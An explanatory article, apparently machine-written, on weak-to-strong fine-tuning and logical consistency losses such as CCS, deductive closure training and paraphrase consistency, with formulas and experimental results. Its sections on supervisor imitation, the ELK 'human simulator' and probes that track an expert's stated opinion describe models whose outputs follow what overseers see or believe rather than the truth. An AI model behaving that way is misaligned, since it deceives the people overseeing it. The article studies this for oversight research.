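# Logical consistency losses combined with weak labels in weak-to-strong fine-tuning

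## Weak labels, and the two things a strong student can learn from them

Weak-to-strong fine-tuning trains a capable AI model on answers from a less capable source. This source, the *weak supervisor*, is either a smaller model or a person, and its answers are *weak labels*, some of which are wrong. The model that learns from them, the *strong student*, is a language model that has already gone through pretraining, the long first phase of learning to predict text. It then gets a shorter round of training on one task, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct. Adding a logical consistency loss to this training penalises the student for answers that cannot all be right together, such as accepting both a claim and its negation. Researchers combine weak labels with this loss in the hope that enforcing logical consistency will correct some of the weak supervisor's mistakes.

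Interest in weak labels comes from a worry about human oversight. Developers shape chat assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare outputs and training reinforces the ones they prefer. This works while people can tell a good output from a bad one. But nobody can reliably vet a million lines of intricate code, and a rater who tries will give the model mistaken labels. To study the problem before superhuman models arrived, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model to represent the fallible human and a large one to represent the superhuman student.

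### The set-up and its score

The team, at OpenAI, first fine-tuned a small pretrained model on *golden labels*, meaning ground-truth answers. That model then answered a fresh set of examples, and its answers became the weak labels. On the language tasks, these were probabilities (such as a 70% chance of being correct) rather than yes-or-no answers. The team then fine-tuned the student, a larger pretrained model, on the weak labels. Finally, they fine-tuned the large model on golden labels instead, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. This golden-label ceiling is used only for measurement, because nobody has golden labels in the situation that motivates the research.

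From the three accuracies they computed the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%. Then PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5, so the student has closed half the gap. PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

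Because PGR is a ratio, a student at 79% between a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling at 80% also scores 0.5, even though it gained only one point. PGR also doesn't show how the student improved. Out of 100 questions, the 60% supervisor misses 40 and the 70% student misses 30. The student may have corrected ten of the supervisor's mistakes and copied the other thirty, or it may have corrected twenty-five and added fifteen of its own. To distinguish these cases, we have to measure separately how often the student repeats the supervisor's errors.

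### Two rules that fit the same labels

It is a little odd that a student can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Burns and colleagues suggest that the labels don't need to teach the student much. A large model that can write complicated code presumably already represents whether code does what the user asked for, so the labels need only pick out that feature. But weak labels fit another feature at least as well.

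The student could learn either to answer correctly or to answer as the supervisor would, including its mistakes. The second rule is called *supervisor imitation*. Both rules give the same answer on every example that the supervisor labels correctly.

The distinction comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. A second part, the reporter, answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" and learns from answers that people give after watching the footage. If a thief takes the diamond and rigs the camera to keep showing it in place, the predictor must represent the rigging somewhere in its computation to predict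 the footage correctly. A *direct translator* is a reporter that converts this internal representation into human terms, so it answers no. A *human simulator* is a reporter that uses only the predicted footage to work out what a person watching it would conclude, so it answers yes.

When ARC announced the report, it said the core difficulty was learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same pair of terms for models whose internal features may track the truth while their outputs track what an evaluator can see.

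If every training label is correct, the translator and the simulator give identical answers on the training set and so have the same loss. Which one training finds then depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to favour some solutions over others. A wrong label gives the simulator lower loss, because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues treat this as the lesser problem and mostly assume perfect labels, because they see several promising ways to tolerate imperfect ones. But they have low error rates in mind. For example, if an honest reporter takes 10,000 examples to learn, they say training can tolerate an error rate significantly below one in 10,000. A weak supervisor with 80% accuracy has an error rate of one in five, more than two thousand times that limit.

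ARC looks for worst cases, so it counts a training strategy as a failure if its researchers can describe one plausible world in which the strategy produces the simulator. This shows that imitation can happen but gives little indication of how often it does. The frequency depends heavily on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes.

### Systematic and scattered errors

A *systematic error* is a mistake that the supervisor repeats across every rephrasing, negation and related claim. A *scattered error* changes with the wording or by chance, so related labels contradict each other. The table gives an invented example of each, in which a supervisor consistently treats Sydney as the capital of Australia and makes inconsistent mistakes in multiplication.

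| Claim | Supervisor's label | Golden label |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | true | false |
| Sydney is not the capital of Australia | false | true |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | false | true |
| 17 × 24 = 408 | true | true |
| The product of 17 and 24 is 408 | false | true |

The three labels about Australia are all wrong, but they are consistent with each other. The two labels about multiplication cannot both be right, and you can tell this without doing the calculation.

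Suppose a supervisor gives yes-or-no labels with 80% accuracy, and a student is trained on them with cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to the label. A student that always favours the true answer does best by giving it probability 0.8, for an average loss of −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50. A student that predicts every label with certainty, including the wrong ones, has a loss of 0, but this is possible only if the errors are predictable from the question. If the errors are random, no student can get below 0.50 without memorising individual examples, and a student that reaches 0.50 favours the true answer every time. So training can push a student towards copying one supervisor's errors and towards the true answers with another, even if both supervisors are equally accurate.

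Burns and colleagues tested this with synthetic supervisors. They took a language model's internal representation of SciQ, a set of science questions, and trained the supervisor on some of its features and the student on all of them, so that the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student improved little on the supervisor, and agreed with it considerably more often than the supervisor was right. When they instead trained the student on golden labels, with enough randomly flipped to match the weak supervisor's accuracy, it was much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the labels of an easily imitated supervisor, the student filtered out the flips but kept the supervisor's own mistakes, so its accuracy was roughly what the supervisor's had been before the flips.

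In a harsher test, the researchers made imitation trivial by adding the weak supervisor's verdict to every prompt, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct", and asking what the student thought. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and an auxiliary loss that reinforces the student's own confident predictions raised it only to 0.046.

For simple learners there is an exact statement of what the student keeps. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse squared loss and, as their main case, a linear student that projects the labels onto the functions it is able to represent. Split the supervisor's error *e* into *Pe*, the part the student can represent, and *Qe*, the rest:

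supervisor's mean squared error = ‖*Pe*‖² + ‖*Qe*‖²

student's mean squared error = *A* + ‖*Pe*‖²

Here *A* is the error that the student would have even with golden labels. The student beats its supervisor when ‖*Qe*‖² is larger than *A*, and it inherits all of the supervisor's error that it can represent. Fine-tuning a large language model is not linear, so the formula does not carry over directly. Still, it suggests that a student with richer representations may also be able to represent more of the supervisor's mistakes.

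More labels of the same kind do not help. Imagine two worlds where a supervisor gives identical labels to identical questions, but the labels are right in one world and the supervisor is systematically wrong in the other. A training method that uses only the questions and labels produces the same student in both, so the student has learned the wrong thing in at least one of them. Li and Cai construct a formal pair of such worlds. Training on one particular supervisor's labels lowers squared error by 3 relative to that supervisor in the first world and raises it by 1 in the second. Without golden labels, no procedure can guarantee better than chance accuracy in predicting whether training will lower or raise the error, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

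The labels alone don't determine which of the two a student learns. In a pretrained student, the obvious candidate for the deciding factor is *salience*, which is how readily the model picks out a feature as the one that explains a set of labels. Harris and colleagues connect this to the finding that neural networks tend to fit simpler functions first. For a student that already represents the truth well, "the true answer" may be a simpler account of the labels than "the true answer, except where this supervisor makes mistakes". The same tendency favors the supervisor's mistakes when they follow a simple pattern. If raters reward agreement with the user, for example, "agree with the user" is a short rule that greatly reduces the loss.

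### Plain fine-tuning in 2023

With real supervisors and no special losses, salience let students recover part of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They converted 22 language classification datasets into yes-or-no tasks, on which PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, where models had to find the best move, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It could pass 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size, but for a given supervisor it was lower for larger students. Reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, is the task closest to how developers actually supervise assistants. It gave the worst results, with a PGR of about 0.1 that almost never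 exceeded 0.2.

The training curves suggest that the student first learns the true task and later learns to imitate the supervisor. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on golden labels often rose and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. Stopping at the point of highest accuracy would have raised PGR by about 0.05 in reward modelling and 0.15 on the language tasks, but finding that point requires golden labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes a similar pattern in a small two-layer network with abundant data, where the student corrects labels early on and overtraining can then degrade it. *Trust Functions* (2026) lists as a limitation of the approach a persistent gap between weakly supervised students and models trained on ground truth.

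The 2023 figures may also be too optimistic. Pretraining had not taught those students to predict a small model's mistakes, and larger students repeated fewer of them. Human mistakes may be easier for a student to imitate. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will think and say, and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists human beliefs among the features that may be more salient to a model than truth. Using a model as the supervisor may not avoid the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes are becoming more correlated as their capabilities improve, and that similarity between supervisor and student predicts how much weak-to-strong training will gain.

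Logical consistency provides some evidence about the truth that does not depend on the supervisor. Burns and colleagues named consistency as one property that the desired student should have and that researchers may be able to measure without golden labels. Many learnable mistakes would fail a consistency check. In one of their synthetic tests, the longest prompts had the wrong labels, and the student learned this pattern quickly, but a shorter wording of the same question would have kept its correct label. Similarly, a rater who approves whatever the user proposes will approve opposite answers from two different users. Burns and colleagues or Harris and colleagues might call both errors systematic because they follow a pattern, but they are scattered in the stricter sense, because the label changes while the fact does not. Training the student only to fit the labels does not discourage either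 error, whereas also training it to give one answer to a question, regardless of the wording's length or who asks, does. The rule that a question has one right answer holds whether or not the labels follow it.

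## Writing negation, paraphrase and exclusivity rules as losses

To train a student on the rule that a question has one right answer, developers turn the rule into a penalty that shrinks as the student's answers become more consistent. They take a group of related claims, record the probability *p* that the student gives to each claim being true, and compute a penalty that is zero when those probabilities are consistent with the rule. The formula doesn't use labels, so it works on claims that nobody has checked.

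### Five rules and their penalties

The five rules in the table all have the same squared form. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used this form for negation. Burns was also the first author of the later paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

| Rule | Related inputs | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | a claim *x* and its negation | (*p*(*x*) + *p*(not *x*) − 1)² |
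| Order swap | "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" | (*p*(A better) + *p*(B better) − 1)² |
| Paraphrase | several wordings of one claim | average of (*p* of each wording − mean *p*)² |
| Exclusivity | two different answers *a* and *b* | max(0, *p*(*a*) + *p*(*b*) − 1)² |
| Implication | a claim *a* that entails a claim *b* | max(0, *p*(*a*) − *p*(*b*))² |

If a student assigns probability 0.9 to a claim and 0.3 to its negation, the sum exceeds 1 by 0.2, so the negation penalty is 0.2² = 0.04. The order-swap penalty applies the same formula to comparisons of two replies shown in both orders. If the student assigns a 70% chance of being better to whichever reply comes first, the penalty is (0.7 + 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16.

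Exclusivity and implication rules constrain the probabilities in only one direction. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is the capital of Australia" cannot both be true, so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 give a loss of 0.25. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 give no loss, because the student can assign the remaining probability to other cities. "Rex is a poodle" entails "Rex is a dog", so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, respectively, give a loss of 0.09, while swapping them gives no loss.

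For paraphrases, many researchers replace the squared differences with a divergence, which compares whole probability distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from *P* to *Q* is the sum of *P* ln(*P*/*Q*) over the possible answers. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows quickly when one wording gets a near-certain answer that another wording does not. Squared difference penalizes a gap between 0.50 and 0.51 as much as a gap between 0.98 and 0.99, whereas KL summed over both directions penalizes the second gap nearly 18 times as much. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this symmetric version so that neither wording is the target for the other.

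### How to satisfy a rule without knowing anything

A student can get a negation penalty of zero by giving every claim a probability of 0.5. To remove this solution, Burns, Ye and colleagues add a confidence term, which is the square of the smaller probability:

loss = (*p*(*x*) + *p*(not *x*) − 1)² + min(*p*(*x*), *p*(not *x*))²

| *p*(*x*), *p*(not *x*) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
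|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05, 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A student that assigns probability 0.5 to both a claim and its negation now gets a higher loss than one that mildly contradicts itself. The last row shows that the confidence term doesn't work alone either, since a student could bring it to zero by assigning both statements a probability of zero.

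The confidence term also penalises uncertainty that the evidence justifies. Even if 0.7 is the best estimate, the term adds 0.09 to the student's loss. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political value claims, for which a good method should give intermediate scores. The methods they tested, including probes trained with this loss, were often at least as confident about the politics as about the maths. The confidence term can't be the only reason, because some prompting-only methods were overconfident too.

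Paraphrase rules have a different trivial solution, which is to give the same answer to everything. This happened when the medical vision-language team trained on paraphrase consistency alone. Their model answered "Yes" to every question, whatever the image, and its accuracy fell to chance. They fixed this by adding the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the correct answer *y* for both wordings:

loss = consistency + λ(−log *p*(*y* given the original) − log *p*(*y* given the paraphrase))

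The weight λ sets how much the labels count relative to agreement. A negation rule would also have penalised this particular collapse, because answering "Yes" to both "Is there a fracture?" and "Is there no fracture?" gives the maximum loss of 1.

There is also a single formula that handles confidence without an extra term. Imagine drawing a true-or-false verdict for each claim independently, using the student's probabilities. The *semantic loss* is the negative logarithm of the chance that the verdicts obey the rule. For negation, exactly one verdict has to be "true", and the chance of that is:

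*p*(*x*)(1 − *p*(not *x*)) + (1 − *p*(*x*))*p*(not *x*)

At (0.5, 0.5) this chance is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, while at (0.95, 0.05) the chance is 0.905 and the loss is 0.10. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning the question-answering model Macaw-Large with semantic loss made it more factual and more consistent.

### Contrast-consistent search

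Burns, Ye and colleagues used their two-term loss to train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, without fine-tuning the model itself. Their method is called *contrast-consistent search* (CCS).

1. **Build contrast pairs.** Take an unlabelled question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and complete it once with "Yes" and once with "No". For other tasks the two endings could be "positive" and "negative".
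2. **Record the activations.** Run both versions through the model and keep the vector of activations at the last token, usually from the last layer.
3. **Normalise.** Subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector.
4. **Train the probe.** The probe multiplies each normalised vector by a set of weights, adds a constant and squashes the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Gradient descent finds the weights and the constant that minimise the two-term loss. The team did this ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss.
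5. **Answer the question.** Average *p*(Yes version) and 1 − *p*(No version), and see whether the result is above 0.5.

The loss is nearly useless without the third step. The two versions of a question differ in their last word as well as in which one is true, so a probe that detected only the last word could give every "Yes" version a probability of 1 and every "No" version a probability of 0. Its answers would be perfectly consistent and confident, giving a loss of zero, but would contain no information about cats. Subtracting the averages removes the overall difference between the two words. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent remaining difference may still not be knowledge.

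The loss does not determine a probe's sign, even when the probe separates true statements from false ones. Because (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95) have the same loss, a probe that marks true statements as true does no better than one that marks them as false. Burns, Ye and colleagues scored each set of test predictions both as given and with the labels flipped, then took the higher accuracy. No score could therefore fall below 50%, and the golden labels supplied one bit of information that the method did not.

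In an appendix they describe a way to tell, without labels, which of the probe's two groups is the true one. If the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237" in different groups, one must be true and the other false, so their conjunction ("cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237") must be false. The probe will therefore put the conjunction in the false group, provided that the model can evaluate such conjunctions. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctions in this way in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.

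Replacing every probability *p* with 1 − *p* leaves the negation, order-swap and paraphrase penalties unchanged, so they can't distinguish a student's original answers from the flipped ones. Implication penalties can, because a student that correctly gave "Rex is a poodle" 0.2 and "Rex is a dog" 0.9 would now give them 0.8 and 0.1, for a penalty of 0.49. Exclusivity penalties also work when both answers are false, because the flipped student would rate both as true. Weak labels can identify the correct version too, as long as the supervisor is right more often than not.

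The results looked promising in 2022. The team tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, ranging from movie reviews to common-sense reasoning. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. On the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after an adjustment that made each model choose both answers equally often. A probe trained on golden labels reached 83.7%. CCS accuracy also varied less with prompt wording, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for the adjusted direct answers.

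One test put a list of absurd questions and answers before each prompt (for example, that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon). UnifiedQA's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A list of correct answers had much the same effect, so the prefix may simply have been unfamiliar input, and the test does not establish that the model internally represented correct answers it failed to output.

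It is also unclear how much the loss itself contributed. The team took the difference between the two normalised vectors in each pair and found the direction in which these differences vary most. This method uses no consistency loss, yet its accuracy averaged 70.1%, about a point below CCS. Most of the accuracy seems to come from the contrast pairs and the normalisation. Later, EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, reported that CCS's performance varied widely between runs, datasets and models, and proposed a successor called VINC-S.

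### Repairing labels instead of penalising them

A penalty is soft, because the student can still break a rule if doing so lowers the total loss. The alternative is to find contradictory answers and change them until no contradiction remains. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes BeliefBank, which stores a model's answers and passes them to a weighted MaxSAT solver. The solver looks for the assignment of true and false that satisfies constraints with the greatest total weight. BeliefBank needed handwritten implications, whereas a later system, ConCoRD, gets them from a model that detects whether one sentence entails another.

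Both systems correct a model's answers rather than its weights. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) instead fine-tunes the model on the corrected labels. Given a seed statement, which the model can write itself, the model generates further statements that the seed implies or contradicts. It then assigns each statement a probability of being true. The method chooses the most probable consistent set of labels for the whole group and uses it for fine-tuning.

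Suppose the seed is "Sydney is the capital of Australia", with a probability of 0.6, and the model generates the contradicting statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia", with a probability of 0.7. Both can't be true, which leaves three options:

- Sydney true, Canberra false: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
- Sydney false, Canberra true: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28
- both false: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

Hard repair picks Canberra and trains the student on it as a fact. The soft exclusivity penalty would push both probabilities down equally. If both fell by the same amount until the penalty reached zero, they would end up at 0.45 and 0.55, so the student would favour Canberra only slightly.

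Hard repair gives a clearer training signal, but it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the model had given Sydney 0.9, accepting Sydney and rejecting Canberra would score 0.27, and the reverse would score 0.07. The repair would then mark the true statement about Canberra as false, and training would teach the model to reject it. The soft penalty would also favour Sydney, but only by 0.6 to 0.4. Internal coherence maximization, which searches for labels without a supervisor, also includes a repair step.

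### When the pairs are faulty

These formulas all assume that the claims are related as the rule requires. "All swans are white" and "No swans are white" are both false, so they are not negations of each other, though they may look like it. A student that correctly gives each of them 0.02 has a negation penalty of (0.04 − 1)², or 0.92, close to the maximum of 1. When both claims may be false, the exclusivity rule is the right one, and its penalty for this student is zero.

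Benchmarks can hide this problem. In two of the ten datasets in the CCS experiments, the task is to identify a text's topic, from 4 options in one dataset and 14 in the other. To turn these into two-way questions, Burns, Ye and colleagues paired the correct topic with a random wrong one, so exactly one answer was true. That pairing requires golden labels. If someone without them picked two of the 14 topics at random, the correct one would be included only one time in seven. Otherwise, both answers would be false, and the negation rule would push the probe to accept one of them.

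Exact negations cause trouble too, because language models often misread them. The survey mentions that Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tested six base models (models without chat training) and found accuracy of at least 88.7% on affirmative prompts but much lower accuracy on negated ones. Because the penalty treats a claim and its negation alike, misreading "not" can make the student less sure of a claim it had right. If the student gives a true claim 0.95 and its negation 0.8, lowering both equally until they sum to 1 would bring them to 0.575 and 0.425.

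Developers could avoid the word "not" by asking separately how likely a claim is to be true and how likely it is to be false. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) found that these probabilities often don't sum to one. In all the models tested, the gap was larger than the change caused by paraphrasing. Explicit negation widened the gap for a Qwen and a Llama model but narrowed it for a Gemma model, so developers probably have to find the best way to phrase a negation for each student separately.

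A paraphrase can change a question's meaning. If "Did the drug reduce deaths?" becomes "Did the drug help patients?", the right answer may change, and a paraphrase loss would train the student to ignore a real difference. Generators that stick closely to the original are safer, but their wordings vary less and so test the student less well. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) measured this trade-off on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Some paraphrasing models kept the meaning but hardly varied the wording, and others did the opposite. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 did both fairly well with prompting alone, so changes in meaning may be getting easier to avoid.

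One defence is to have the model check its own pairs. Akyürek and colleagues had the model confirm that each generated statement followed from the seed or contradicted it, and kept only those it confirmed with high probability. In their main unsupervised experiment, this left 313 of 586 statements and barely changed accuracy (83.7% against 83.5%). In a larger experiment, which also generated statements related to the test claims, the check removed about half of the 28,711 statements and raised accuracy from 80.3% to 85.5%.

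### Whether accuracy rose along with consistency

Several teams have fine-tuned language models for consistency without a weak supervisor. Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, gave the 3-billion-parameter T0 model each unlabelled example under several differently worded prompts. Their method, *swarm distillation*, picks two of these prompts at random and trains the model to answer one the way it answered the other.

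Since the model could satisfy this by giving one label to everything, they updated only a small number of added parameters and stopped training according to *Fleiss' kappa*, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If 95% of all answers are "yes", the answers to two prompts would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 92% gives a kappa of 0.16. If the answers split evenly, chance agreement is 50%, and an observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6.

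Accuracy rose on 9 of 11 datasets, in one case from 64.6% to 75.2%. But accuracy and consistency, measured by kappa, did not always move together. On WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to, kappa rose from 0.255 to 0.462 while accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.3%. On ANLI R1, a test of whether one text follows from another, kappa fell from 0.221 to 0.145 while accuracy rose from 34.6% to 38.4%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the WSC result to a poor stopping point, chosen using kappa. If golden labels had been used to choose the stopping point, accuracy would have improved on all 11 datasets. That explanation is fair, but it also means that the most consistent version of the model wasn't the most accurate.

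Deductive closure training produced larger gains. On CREAK, a set of claims about people, places and things, Llama 2 7B went from 71.7% accuracy with ordinary prompting to 83.5%, using only statements that it had written itself. When Akyürek and colleagues skipped the step that picks a consistent labelling, accuracy reached only 77.5%. They also tested the models on pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values:

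| Training | Both claims marked true | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompting) | 34.4% | 63.2% |
| Seed statements only | 20.4% | 72.2% |
| Seeds and contradictions | 12.0% | 72.0% |
| Seeds, implications and contradictions | 19.2% | 73.0% |

Training on the seed statements alone, without implications or contradictions, produced nearly all of the accuracy gain. Adding contradictions cut the number of incoherent pairs by a further 40% or so but did not change accuracy. The consistency rules therefore explain little of the accuracy gain.

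*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trained models that look up documents before answering to give similar answers to paraphrased questions. With consistency as the only reward, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 42.0% to 51.5% on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 59.0% even though consistency improved a lot.

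*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of when consistency training also improves accuracy. It presents each question to a model in 4 to 15 wordings. If more than half the wordings produce the same answer, it trains the model to give that answer under every wording. It also adds divergence terms that pull the model's predictions under wordings that produce a different or uncertain answer towards its predictions under those that confidently produce the majority answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over the same 11 datasets, agreement between wordings rose by 11.6 points and F1, an accuracy measure that balances false alarms against misses, rose by 8.9. In the paper's tests, swarm distillation raised F1 by only 1.4 points and slightly lowered agreement.

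Majority voting alone accounted for 8.4 of the 8.9 points, so the divergence terms added little. The method works because the model's errors were mostly scattered, so the answer it gave to most rewordings of a question was usually right. The gains still depended partly on labels, because the team used golden labels to decide which version of each model to keep. Where the majority was unreliable, the same training made the answers more uniform without making them better. The majority was least reliable on WiC, a task that tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. After training on WiC, Llama-3.2-3B gave consistent answers 65.1% of the time, up from 59.5%, but its F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8.

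## Why consistent answers need not be true

Llama-3.2-3B became more consistent and less accurate on WiC because consistency rules constrain only how answers relate to each other. Many sets of answers can satisfy the same rules, and at most one of them is entirely true. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*, meaning that the constraints do not determine which set is the true one.

### Counting the consistent answers

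A set of *n* unrelated claims and their negations contains 2*n* statements, which can be marked true or false in 2²ⁿ ways. The negation rule permits 2ⁿ of these labellings, since the label on each claim fixes the label on its negation. With 20 claims, the rule cuts about a trillion labellings to 1,048,576, but these still include every possible combination of true and false for the 20 claims. Adding paraphrases doesn't reduce the number further, because each new wording adds one statement and one rule that fixes its label.

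Rules that connect different claims do narrow the choice. Suppose a supervisor believes that whales are fish, as many people once did:

| Claim | Truth | Myth |
|---|---|---|
| Whales are fish | false | true |
| Whales are mammals | true | false |
| Whales breathe through gills | false | true |
| Whales suckle their young | true | false |

Four linking rules apply, all of them correct:

- Whales are either fish or mammals, and not both.
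- Fish have gills.
- Mammals suckle their young.
- No animal with gills suckles its young.

The negation rule permits 16 labellings of the four claims. The rule about fish or mammals cuts these to 8, and the other three rules cut them to 2, which are the columns of the table. The rules don't favour either column. More rules about anatomy may not help, because someone who thinks whales are fish can also believe they are cold-blooded.

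We can train a student on this supervisor's labels with a total loss equal to the label loss plus λ times the consistency loss. If the student confidently repeats the myth, both losses are near zero. If it confidently tells the truth, the consistency loss is still near zero, but the label loss is high because the student contradicts all four labels. The myth's advantage is therefore the same however large λ is.

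The supervisor may also write the rules. If it adds a rule that any animal living its whole life at sea is a fish, the true answers, unlike the mythical ones, break that rule. Raising λ would then push the student further from the truth.

### Any yes-or-no feature can minimise the CCS loss

Burns and colleagues built CCS on the idea that truth has logical properties that few other features of a model share. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no feature of a question can bring both the consistency and confidence terms of the CCS loss to zero.

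Their construction is short. Pick any feature *h* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for others, such as whether the question has an even number of words. Then define a probe that outputs:

*p*(Yes version) = *h*, *p*(No version) = 1 − *h*

The two outputs always sum to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though its answers depend on the number of words in the question and not on any facts about cats. It answers no to "Are cats mammals?", which has three words, and yes to "Are all cats mammals?", which has four.

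A second theorem shows that any trained probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers without changing its consistency term. Wherever the probe disagrees with the chosen answer, both of its outputs are replaced with 1 minus their value. If the probe gave 0.9 to the Yes version and 0.3 to the No version, it now gives 0.1 and 0.7, and its answer changes from yes to no. The sum of the outputs goes from 1.2 to 0.8. Both sums differ from 1 by 0.2, so the consistency term, which squares that difference, is 0.04 in both cases.

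The flip would change the original confidence term, because that term is small only when an output is near 0. This biases the loss toward low probabilities, so among probes that output the same probability for everything, the one that outputs 0.4 has the lowest loss. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by squaring the smallest of *p*(Yes), *p*(No), 1 − *p*(Yes) and 1 − *p*(No). In the example, that gives 0.1² = 0.01 both before and after the flip, so the total loss stays at 0.05.

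CCS needs one bit of outside information to determine the probe's sign. The second theorem shows that the loss also allows flipping the answer to each question separately. For *n* questions, this leaves *n* bits undetermined, which gives the same 2ⁿ labellings as before.

The theorems concern which probes could have a low loss, and training may never find most of them. CCS uses a linear probe, which can detect a feature only if the model's activations represent it along some direction, and they may not represent the parity of a word count this way. The probe that training finds also depends on the model, the prompt and the optimiser. So the theorems show that a low loss does not establish that a probe has found knowledge, but CCS could still find knowledge in practice for other reasons.

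The blogger aizi worried that CCS might find some other *truth-like* feature, one that gives a statement and its negation probabilities of *p* and 1 − *p*. Burns replied by email that, empirically, CCS seemed to work rather than find stranger features.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding stranger features to the prompts. They used three language models: Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B (also used in the original CCS experiments) and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. They trained CCS probes on each model's activations and applied two methods with no consistency loss to the same activations. The first was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation and had nearly matched CCS in 2022. The second was k-means, which sorts the pairs into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random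 starting points.

The first distractor was a random word. The task was to tell whether a film review was positive or negative, and half of the prompts ended with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". On Chinchilla, CCS, PCA and k-means had all classified the reviews well without the extra word. With it, their accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing. PCA, k-means and a substantial number of the CCS probes now sorted the reviews by the final word with 100% accuracy.

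The second distractor was the opinion of Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The prompt then gave the review, Alice's randomly chosen opinion of it (positive or negative), and a request for the model's own view. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment.

In a subtler test, the researchers never stated Alice's opinion on the question being asked. The task was to pick a text's topic from two options. Three worked examples showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, which she refused to name because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did well on everything else. The probes differed only in their random starting values. PCA and k-means mostly kept giving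 the right answer.

The effects varied between models:

| Distractor | Chinchilla-70B | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed" after a film review | Sentiment accuracy fell to 50% | Similar, from a lower starting accuracy | More resistant, though some CCS probes found the word |
| Alice's stated opinion | One mention was enough | One mention was enough | Took about five mentions |
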